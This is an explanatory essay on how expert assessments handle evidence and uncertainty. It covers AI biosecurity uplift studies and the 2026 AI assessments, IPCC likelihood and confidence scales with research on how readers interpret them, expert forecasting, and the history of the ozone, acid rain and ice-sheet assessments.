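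In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards, such as filters to block answers to dangerous questions. OpenAI called its measures for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 reached the company's threshold for stricter protection, but could not rule out that further tests would show it did. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning under the company's framework. These decisions, made under uncertainty, depended on how bad the harm could be as well as how likely it was, so a company might make the same decision even if it thought the harm was unlikely.

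OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and the best models approach or exceed expert scores on a range of related tests. However, these tests measure only a model's knowledge, so they don't show what a novice could do with its help.

Uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people by comparing those who have access to one with those who have only the internet. According to Bengio and colleagues, the early studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. Bengio and colleagues also cite a more recent study, from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

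In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without instruction on five tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading language models of the time, with safety classifiers turned off. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

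Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on any single task either, although the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five. A vote count could therefore give zero out of five by counting significant differences, or four out of five by counting higher success rates. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 14 would do so with AI, and the interval gives a range of 7 to 26. The researchers had registered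 their main outcome in advance but chose this model after seeing the data. The alternatives they tried gave broadly similar overall estimates.

### Why nobody can pool this evidence

| Evidence | What it concerns | Point of comparison | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safeguards | Whether to release a model with extra protection | The company's own threshold | A decision |
| Model tests | The quality of a model's answers | Human experts | A score or rank |
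| Earlier uplift studies | People's performance, mostly on written tasks | People with only the internet | Effects that vary from none to substantial |
| Laboratory trial | Novices' success at practical tasks | Novices with only the internet | A ratio of success rates |

A meta-analysis can't include a decision to add safeguards, because the decision has no effect size or standard error. The 94% score has a standard error in principle, but it compares a model with experts, and the difference a model makes to a novice can't be calculated from that.

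An average of the results from the uplift studies and the laboratory trial would not describe the risk from any particular model. Both compare people with and without AI, but the average would mix written plans with practical work, and older models with newer ones.

Counting the sources on each side would be worse. Three cautious companies, a high test score and one positive uplift study would outnumber the laboratory trial five to one. But the companies based their decisions largely on tests and studies like these, so the count would include the same evidence more than once.

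### From the evidence to a bounded conclusion

An assessor can instead break the question into parts and decide which evidence best answers each. The tests are good evidence on whether models have relevant knowledge, and they show that models do. The trial should take priority on whether novices can use that knowledge in a laboratory, because Hong and colleagues assigned people at random and measured what they did.

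The trial's main result does not prove that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A gain as large as they had planned for looks unlikely, but a modest one would fit both the low completion rates and the AI group's better progress through the intermediate steps.

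The assessor then has to explain why models that outperform experts on tests helped novices so little. Novices may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. People may also learn practical skills better by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Or the participants may have used the models poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not succeed more often.

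The trial cannot separate these two explanations, and it matters which is right. If the obstacle is skill at using AI, it should shrink as people gain experience, but a lack of practical skill could remain an obstacle even with a much better chatbot.

The next step is to ask how far the result applies outside the trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test whether AI could help people obtain them. Ordinary users of the same models would probably have received less help, since the safety classifiers would have been on. Models have improved since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. An average over 77 people is also a poor guide to what the one novice in a thousand who is unusually able and determined could do, and that person's success alone could be enough to cause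 a disaster.

The safeguards add little to this reasoning, because they show that three companies could not exclude a serious risk, which the tests already suggested. The trial also does not show that the companies were wrong, because a modest increase in the chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions.

The evidence indicates that models available in mid-2025 had a good deal of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but probably gave novices no more than modest help, on average, with practical laboratory tasks. An average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task is unlikely. The evidence does not show how much later models help, how much any model helps trained biologists, or how much AI affects the whole process of making a weapon.

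Another assessor might give the most weight to Anthropic's uplift study, reasoning that acquiring a weapon takes more than laboratory work, and conclude that there is more reason for concern. That would be defensible if the assessor explained the choice, as the SWiM guideline recommends.

### How the two AI assessments put it

Bengio and colleagues published their 2026 report shortly before Hong and colleagues' trial came out. They call the evidence on real-world uplift "mixed", which is still accurate. They also write that controlled studies and new tests suggest AI can provide substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, and that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Hong and colleagues' trial is a larger study, and it does not confirm a substantial gain in the laboratory. The claim of substantially more help now needs to be qualified, at least for novices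 doing practical work with the models of mid-2025.

Bengio and colleagues mention an unfinished uplift study paid for by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. This was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the Forum helped to fund. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but, according to the researchers, no authority over the trial's design. AI companies might welcome a finding of low risk, so it helps that the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and that the assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

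The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported five months after the trial. Its executive summary warns that advanced AI "may allow novice private actors" to do harm in several fields, and lists biotechnology alongside fraud, disinformation and financial manipulation. The trial does not contradict this, since "may" covers both remote and strong possibilities. But the evidence differs greatly across these fields. Criminals already use AI for fraud, as Bengio and colleagues document, while the evidence on novices and biological weapons consists of tests, stand-in tasks and precautions. A minister who read only the summary's warning could not tell that the evidence for these two risks differs.

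## How assessments state uncertainty and what readers understand

The "may" in the UN Panel's warning about novices could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. Climate assessors try to avoid this vagueness with calibrated language, in which a published scale ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability or levels of confidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two such scales, one for confidence and one for likelihood.

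### The IPCC's two scales

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Each chapter team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. The team then combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, and Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that the same two ratings may lead to different levels of confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report those two ratings and give no level of confidence.

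Likelihood expresses the probability of an event or outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". "About as likely as not" means the evidence points to a middling probability. Authors are not allowed to use it to mean that nobody knows.

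The IPCC used both scales in one sentence about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. The IPCC judged an abrupt transition or collapse in the 21st century "very unlikely" under the scenarios considered, and added "high confidence" in brackets.

To write this sentence, an author team following the guidance would look at what models, observations and theory indicate about the currents. Good evidence and broad agreement among experts would justify high confidence. The team would then estimate the probability of a collapse, from model runs or by asking experts. An estimate between 0 and 10% corresponds to "very unlikely". High confidence applies to the judgement that a collapse is improbable, and doesn't make a collapse more probable.

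A government reading the sentence still has a decision to make, because a risk of up to one in ten is large for an event this damaging. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe improbable outcomes for this reason. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the group discusses it.

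IPCC authors do not always apply the scales as intended. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of experts who were contributing to the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle. Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with half of the 26 engineers. The experts also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with medium confidence than when it came with high confidence, although the official table gives the same range for both. People who trust an estimate less have good reason to widen its range, so the table may be partly at fault.

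### What readers make of the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how readers interpret these terms. The researchers recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. They had changed the likelihood term in four of the sentences so that each of the four main terms appeared three times. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

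Participants were in four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table. A third saw the official range printed beside each term. The fourth saw a narrower range, such as one five percentage points wide for "very likely" instead of ten.

In the two groups whose text had no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official ranges. With numbers, the share fell to 41%. Readers tended to err towards the middle of the scale. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers and 17% with them, although the official maximum is 10%. For "very likely", the medians were 86% and 90%, but a quarter of participants put that term below 70%.

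One of the "very unlikely" sentences was an earlier version of the AMOC finding. Others were awkward to read, including one in which it was "very unlikely" that hot extremes would not continue to become more frequent. Such double negatives could confuse readers, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the wording of particular sentences probably explains little of the result.

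In 2014, Budescu and three colleagues published a much larger version of the experiment. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that it covered 25 samples and 17 languages and produced almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a group that had the IPCC's table or to one that saw the numbers beside the words. The share of estimates within the official range was as follows:

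| Term | Official range | With the table only | With numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

With numbers, the average share of correct readings across the four terms rose from 27% to 40%. The gains were largest for the two extreme terms, where the share roughly doubled. Numbers also brought readings in different languages closer together, which is useful for an assessment that many governments share. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took a "very likely" increase in hot extremes to mean a probability of around 70%.

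Readers' probability estimates are closer to 50% than scientists intend, so readers underestimate the chance of events that scientists consider nearly certain and overestimate the chance of events that scientists consider very unlikely. After reading an IPCC report, someone could be less worried about heatwaves than the scientists who wrote it, and more worried about a collapse of the Atlantic currents.

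Even when the sentence included the official range, most estimates fell outside it. Budescu told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have let their own beliefs about the climate influence their answers, even though the researchers had asked only what the IPCC meant. If so, the experiment measured belief as well as understanding, and better formatting can improve only understanding. However, the 2009 study found no consistent link between participants' answers and their attitudes to climate change. Some participants may not have paid attention to the numbers.

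Budescu also recommends changing the official ranges to match ordinary usage. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built new ranges from American participants' answers and tested them on British and Australian participants' answers. On average, 40% to 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the official ones.

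In the better-performing version, "very likely" starts at 75% and "likely" covers 40% to 75%, so an IPCC author could call an outcome "likely" even if its probability was below 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted only four terms, and a full scale of seven might avoid this problem. Even so, new definitions would make findings harder to compare with those in earlier reports, while printing the existing ranges beside the words would not.

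*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) recommends positive terms such as "likely" over negative ones such as "unlikely", because negative terms weaken readers' impression of scientific consensus and evidence. On this advice, the IPCC would write that the AMOC is very likely not to collapse. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both the positive and negative forms, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

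### From volunteers to ministers

Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, a minister reading an assessment has officials to brief her, can ask what a phrase means, and usually sees a finding together with the reasons for it. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, defended the existing method on similar grounds, telling Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and that none had "raised any serious objection".

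The lack of objections is weak evidence that readers understood. People tend to assume that everyone uses terms like "very likely" as they do, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication". A policymaker who misread the term would therefore have had no reason to object.

Even experienced professionals can define the same probability term differently. Ho and colleagues found that the US National Intelligence Council defined "very likely" as 80% to 95%, while UK Defence Intelligence used 75% to 85%. A British official who applied the British definition to an American report would underestimate some of the risks it described.

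The experiments also measured readers' estimates, not their decisions, and a misreading doesn't always change a decision. Suppose a city should build larger storm drains if the chance of heavier rain is above 40%. An official will build them whether they think "very likely" means 70% or 95%. But suppose a port should move inland only if the chance of a serious change in the currents is above 20%. An official who thinks "very unlikely" means 33% will move the port, while one who accepts the assessment's defined range will leave it where it is. To find out how often misreading changes a decision, researchers would need to give officials realistic briefings and record what they recommend.

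### The words in the two AI assessments

The IPCC includes its table defining uncertainty terms in all its reports. Bengio and colleagues do not define such terms in their executive summary or introduction, and the UN Panel does not define them in its executive summary, although both assessments depend on them.

Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, but readers can't tell from the sentence whether the word is used that way here. Bengio and colleagues also call it "plausible" that AI progress between now and 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A reader could assign any one of these outcomes a probability of 5% or 80% without contradicting this claim.

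The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between AI capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel's prediction about longer programming tasks holds only if the current rate of improvement continues. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that authors consider judging the condition and the consequence separately, but the Panel's summary does not state how likely the rate is to continue.

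Adding percentages to these sentences would not be enough, because several of the events they describe are vague. Budescu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about the AMOC finding because they differ on what counts as a large or abrupt change. "A wide range of cognitive tasks" is also vague, and the claim that uses it gives no date, so two experts who both assigned it a probability of 80% might expect very different things.

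The IPCC's confidence scale would help even where no probability is available. On employment, for example, the early evidence is mixed, and Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how large AI's effects will be. An assessor might rate the claim that AI will greatly reduce employment as "limited evidence, low agreement". Another might rate the evidence as medium, and the two could then argue about which rating is right.

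Readers would also learn how far experts agree on each point. The UN Panel describes its whole report as a broad consensus and adds that members need not endorse every point. This makes it easier for 40 people to publish together, but readers cannot tell which findings the members disagreed on.

### Scenarios and forecasts as evidence

Bengio and colleagues use both scenarios and forecasts for the period to 2030, and the two serve different purposes. The OECD's four scenarios range from stagnation to faster improvement in AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute worked with the writing team on forecasts of those capabilities.

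A scenario describes a possible future, usually without giving its probability. Scenarios are mainly used to test plans. A government might ask whether a proposed licensing rule would still work if AI progress stopped or doubled in speed. If the rule works in every scenario, the government has less need to know which is most likely. If it fails in one, the government needs to know that scenario's probability, or at least how its likelihood ranks against the others. Without this information, readers may think all the scenarios are equally likely.

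In a formal expert elicitation, researchers ask a group of forecasters precisely worded questions, collect their probability estimates separately and combine them, often by taking the median. The median doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. If two forecasters give an event a 5% chance, one gives it 20% and two give it 70%, the median is 20%, which only one of the five gave. An assessor who reports the median should also report the spread.

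Elicited forecasts are also not independent of the rest of an assessment, because forecasters read many of the same studies and test results that the assessment draws on. A panel's expectation of rapid progress is therefore an informed interpretation of that evidence, not additional evidence, and its value depends on how well the forecasters interpret what they read.

### Checking the forecasters

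Researchers can check this if the forecasts are numerical. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave each event and the outcome *o*, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen, the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Nobody can calculate a score for a forecaster who called all ten events "plausible".

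The median forecast from one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels was that AI systems would reach 14% on a difficult coding benchmark in 2026, but they reached 33%. The forecast and the result were for different sets of problems, so some of the gap may be due to easier problems rather than faster progress.

Even if the problems were identical, a single result above the median forecast would be unremarkable, because half of all results should fall above a well-judged median. It matters more whether 33% lay inside the range that the forecasters considered realistic. Misses on several benchmarks would be stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but they would not be entirely independent, since one new training technique can raise many scores in the same year. Still, a forecast of less than half the eventual score gives policymakers some reason to suspect that the panel's other short-term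 forecasts are too low. Critics have also accused climate assessments of being too cautious.

### The charge of false precision

The main objection to numerical forecasts in an assessment is that they look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Ho and colleagues note that people often avoid precise numbers for this reason. For example, a minister could read a 12% chance of AI causing some disaster by 2030 as a measurement, even though the number may come from a dozen people's guesses.

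The 2009 experiment supports both sides of this argument. Participants who saw narrower ranges beside the terms gave narrower ranges themselves. For "very likely", the typical width was 11 percentage points, compared with 23 among those who saw the official range. Budescu and colleagues take this as evidence that readers respond properly to more precise information, but readers would probably also follow an assessor whose range was too narrow. Budescu and colleagues themselves hold that a statement should be as precise as the evidence for it.

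Mastrandrea and colleagues apply the same idea in steps. If scientists know only the direction of a change, assessment authors should state their confidence in that direction where possible and give no probability. If the evidence supports a range, authors can give the range and its likelihood. They should give a full probability distribution only when they have high or very high confidence in it.

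Applying these steps strictly would remove most numbers from the parts of an AI assessment where evidence is weakest and the possible harm is greatest. The phrase "could be severe" would then have to cover both a risk of one in ten thousand and a risk of one in five, which call for very different spending. A wide range, such as 1% to 20%, would be more useful to a finance ministry than "could", and its width would show how little the experts know. The assessor would need to label the range as expert opinion and explain who the experts were, how they reached their estimates and how accurate their earlier forecasts had been.

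Numerical forecasts work best for events with a clear definition and a date, such as a score on a named test by the end of 2030. They are less useful for "catastrophic outcomes", at least until someone specifies which outcomes count. But ministers often care most about events that are harder to define. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests and how useful or dangerous they are in practice. A minister with an accurate forecast of a benchmark score could still be unsure how many programmers will lose their jobs.

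## What past environmental assessments show about influence

A minister can understand an assessment correctly and still not act on it. The AI assessments are too new to show how often that happens, so most of what researchers know about influence comes from environmental assessments, some of them 40 years old. For a long time, scholars mainly asked whether such assessments changed policy. AAAS's *Assessing Assessments* (2012), a session at a large American science meeting, pointed out that few had studied how assessments work. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer et al., 2019) does so through interviews and historical research on acid rain, the ozone layer and sea-level rise.

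### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone. Less ozone means more ultraviolet radiation at ground level and more skin cancer. By 1990, American and international bodies had produced ten assessments of the problem, and the NASA scientist Robert Watson had chaired many of them. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out.

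The order of events makes it hard to establish how much assessments influenced the Montreal Protocol, which people often cite as proof that assessments work. In 1985, British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and scientists had not yet settled its cause when governments signed the Protocol. Alarm about the hole may have hurried negotiators as much as any assessment did.

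The case that assessments had influence is stronger after 1987. In March 1988, an international panel of scientists concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible for the ozone hole, and within weeks DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them. But DuPont was also developing substitutes, which made the promise much cheaper to keep. The company might have waited or fought if it had lacked either proof of harm or a substitute, so nobody can say how much the panel's finding contributed.

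Governments also made assessment part of the treaty. They must review the controls at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Later ozone assessments have therefore had known readers and a known schedule, which few other assessments have.

The organisers of the early assessments left out some of the people who knew most about the subject, including Rowland, because these experts had taken public positions on policy and their involvement might have made the results look biased. Rowland and Molina later shared a Nobel Prize for the research. Excluding Rowland may have slowed the agreement, but it didn't prevent it.

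Much of the insider account of the ozone assessments comes from Keynyn Brysse's interviews with ozone scientists and assessment authors between 2008 and 2011. By then, the interviewees had known for about 20 years that the effort to protect the ozone layer had succeeded, and people who remember a success can easily overrate their own part in it.

### Acid rain

The US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years to reduce scientific uncertainty about acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air. Unlike the IPCC, NAPAP funded primary research as well as assessing it. The program cost about half a billion dollars in total.

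The Reagan administration, in office from 1981, held that the science was too uncertain to justify controls. A ten-year research programme suited that position, since officials could always say that better answers were coming. The chairman of a House subcommittee eventually became concerned about NAPAP's progress and asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine, among other things, how far the programme had produced assessments of its own research. When NAPAP published an interim assessment in 1987, critics accused its managers of playing down the damage in the summary.

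J. Laurence Kulp, the research director at the time, remained sceptical about new controls. In an article for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, he called the bills before Congress in 1990 a "crash effort" to halve sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-burning plants, a cut of about 10 million tons a year. Congress passed the law that October, capping emissions from power stations and letting their owners trade permits. NAPAP's final integrated assessment came out the next year, too late for the vote, although legislators had been able to see earlier findings.

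Opinions of NAPAP differ. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation of the integrated assessment, credits the programme with significant science but finds gaps in its coverage of the costs and benefits that mattered most for policy. The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* is much more favourable and treats the 1990 law as the programme's legacy.

The harsher judgement fits the dates better. For most of the decade, NAPAP produced research and the government did not act. Then George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan and proposed controls, and Congress passed a law within two years. The law also required less knowledge than NAPAP had been trying to supply. Congress chose a total cut in emissions that it could pass and relied on the market to achieve it at the lowest cost, so nobody had to work out first how much each power station harmed each lake.

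Still, legislators must have found the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) of some use, because they kept it. According to a later NAPAP report, Congress asked the program to continue assessing the problem and reporting back after 1990. By then the country had a policy, and NAPAP could check whether that policy was working.

### The West Antarctic ice sheet

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, seas would rise by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. NASA has summarised how the IPCC's wording on this changed. In 1990 the IPCC called rapid disintegration "unlikely within the next century", and in 1995 it gave it a low likelihood. In 2001 the IPCC expected the ice sheet to stay stable until 2100 and offered a very uncertain upper limit for losses after that. The 2007 volume on physical science gave no estimate for either period.

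*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews with people involved and IPCC documents to explain why IPCC authors lost confidence in ice-sheet models before they had anything better. The main cause was new evidence that parts of the ice sheet were changing much faster than the models simulated.

They had at least four options, which Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reconstruct:

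- use the models anyway, with warnings
- make rough estimates by several simpler methods and publish them all
- present whatever they could calculate as a probable minimum
- calculate what they could, assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent rate, and leave out any acceleration

The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a note that this range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. O'Reilly and her co-authors think many readers remembered the numbers and forgot the note.

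New evidence cannot fully explain the missing figure, because another group of IPCC authors gave one based on the same science. In the volume on impacts, the IPCC (2007) stated with medium confidence that warming of 1–4°C would cause at least partial loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, raising sea level by 4 to 6 metres or more over centuries to millennia. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the volumes to how the IPCC chose its writing teams and divided the subject into chapters.

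Several of the 2007 authors told their interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with what they had. That is a fair defence, because although individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres, those papers missed the IPCC's deadline. O'Reilly and colleagues reply that the authors could have printed the whole range of plausible figures and said openly that they disagreed. Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, would also include every plausible scenario, even back-of-the-envelope estimates, with a rough likelihood where possible. Although Judith Curry is a climate scientist who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence and Oppenheimer is a long-standing IPCC author, they give similar advice.

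A later episode shows a risk of following that advice. In 2016, the modellers Robert DeConto and David Pollard estimated that Antarctica alone could add a metre to sea level by 2100. The IPCC's 2019 special report on the ocean and ice did not use the result. In Anthropology News, O'Reilly describes hearing DeConto explain why at a climate summit. He and his colleagues had realised that the climate in their model warmed too much and too fast, and they could not finish the correction in time. An assessment that printed every available number in 2016 would have included an estimate that the modellers soon had to revise. Even without that estimate, the top of the IPCC's likely range for sea-level rise passed one metre for the first time.

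### How well the three qualities explain the cases

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues argued in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) that an assessment gains influence when its users find it credible, salient and legitimate, and that the process of making it matters as much as the final report. The US National Research Council gave similar but more practical advice in *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), such as setting a clear mandate and goals that suit decision-makers.

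The acid rain case suggests that salience matters to an assessment's influence. NAPAP's scientists did respected research, but they delivered it late and provided too little information on costs and benefits. The programme's legitimacy also suffered when critics suspected officials of using it to delay a decision.

In the ice sheet case, credibility and salience conflicted, as Oppenheimer and colleagues' objection to leaving out extreme projections shows. In the ozone case, the organisers gave up some expertise to appear fairer. The three qualities help to describe these choices, but organisers can't rely on them to decide which to make. Leaving out Rowland looks harmless today because governments reached an agreement, but if the talks had failed, historians might well list his absence among the reasons.

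That is a general weakness of the test, because researchers usually rate an assessment's salience after they know what governments did with it, and a report that changed nothing is easy to call irrelevant. Another problem is that users can act without a good assessment. In the acid rain case, Congress passed a strong law even though the assessment had served it badly. Users can presumably also ignore an assessment that has all three qualities.

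### When governments approve the text

The IPCC and IPBES seek legitimacy by giving governments a formal role. Governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and an IPBES assessment about three. Governments have no such formal role in the UN's AI panel.

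To approve an IPCC summary, government delegates and authors go through it line by line in the same room until nobody objects to any sentence, number or figure. The authors must confirm that each change agrees with the underlying chapters, which the delegates do not edit. A government that approves a finding stated with medium confidence agrees that the evidence supports that level of confidence, even if it doesn't believe the finding itself.

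Supporters of government approval argue that governments will find it harder to dispute a sentence in a negotiation once they have approved it. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a news report based on interviews with more than a dozen scientists, negotiators and observers, attributes the weight of IPCC assessments partly to approval by every member state. It also reports that international courts have cited the assessments and that IPCC findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal.

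Critics answer that delegates water down the findings. According to The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC*, whose author has studied the organisation for 15 years, negotiations over wording have led to whole sections being deleted and to open conflict between scientists and delegates. In 2014, for instance, governments removed figures showing emissions by countries' income group from the summary on reducing emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

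The response to the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming is evidence both for and against the influence of government approval. A few weeks after governments approved the report's summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked formal recognition of the report at that year's climate summit. They feared that their joint approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. Approval evidently carried enough weight to worry them, but it didn't stop them from resisting the report.

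Governments can also narrow an assessment before the writing starts. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) relays a complaint by Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, about a meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025 that agreed the outlines of the next reports. She wrote that terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" were questioned, replaced or deleted in working documents. Authors can still discuss fossil fuels under a blander heading. But a delegate who removes a subject from the outline, which few people outside the meeting will notice, has less to argue about three years later.

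Some caution, however, comes from scientists rather than delegates. Scientists decided to leave the ice sheet estimate out of the 2007 report, and those O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The IPCC might have published the same numbers even without government involvement.

### Do assessors err on the side of caution?

Brysse and colleagues think the ice sheet decision is part of a pattern in which scientists tend to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama".

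Their evidence comes largely from other researchers' comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations. The 2001 report projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rate between 1993 and 2006 was 3.3 millimetres. Arctic summer sea ice retreated much faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report. No IPCC projection at the time included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

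Brysse and colleagues explain the pattern of cautious estimates partly by what happens to scientists who raise a false alarm. In January 1992, NASA researchers found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, and in February they warned in a press release that an ozone hole might open there that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would publish no more such warnings until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many recent climate scenarios had been more severe than what the IPCC published.

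Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' restraint only partly to political attacks. Many geologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry or party had a stake in the question. Brysse and colleagues conclude that scientists value restraint for its own sake, and suspect that this tendency may be stronger in groups, such as assessment teams, than in individuals.

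The IPCC's record is mixed. One comparison found that its first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and that its middle estimate for sea level was also too high. Temperature projections in the next three reports were about right. On hurricanes, the IPCC stated its conclusions slightly more forcefully than a later review by ten specialists.

There are also fewer independent misses than there seem to be. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that two of the main comparisons use much of the same data. The quantities are also physically connected, since a warmer ocean expands and a melting ice sheet drains into it, so one mistake about heat or ice can produce several bad projections. They also accept that models of a system under steady pressure may lag behind it, which would explain the misses without any bias in the scientists.

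The IPCC has not always left out dramatic possibilities. In its sixth assessment, it included a scenario of very rapid Antarctic ice loss and labelled it as low likelihood. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers in a later study, led from Dartmouth College, consider the scenario highly unlikely. Even if they are right, the IPCC would not have been wrong to include it, because a later study cannot easily refute an assessor who includes an improbable outcome and labels it as improbable.

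The evidence therefore supports only the claim that IPCC authors in the 1990s and 2000s probably underrated sea-level rise, and that their habits of caution probably contributed. It remains unclear whether assessors in other fields share this bias. The ice sheet case cannot settle the question, because the researchers who suggested the bias were already studying that case when they proposed it.

### The Himalayan glaciers

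The IPCC's best-known mistake overstated how fast glaciers would melt. The chapter on Asia in its 2007 impacts volume stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if they kept shrinking at the current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from the press.

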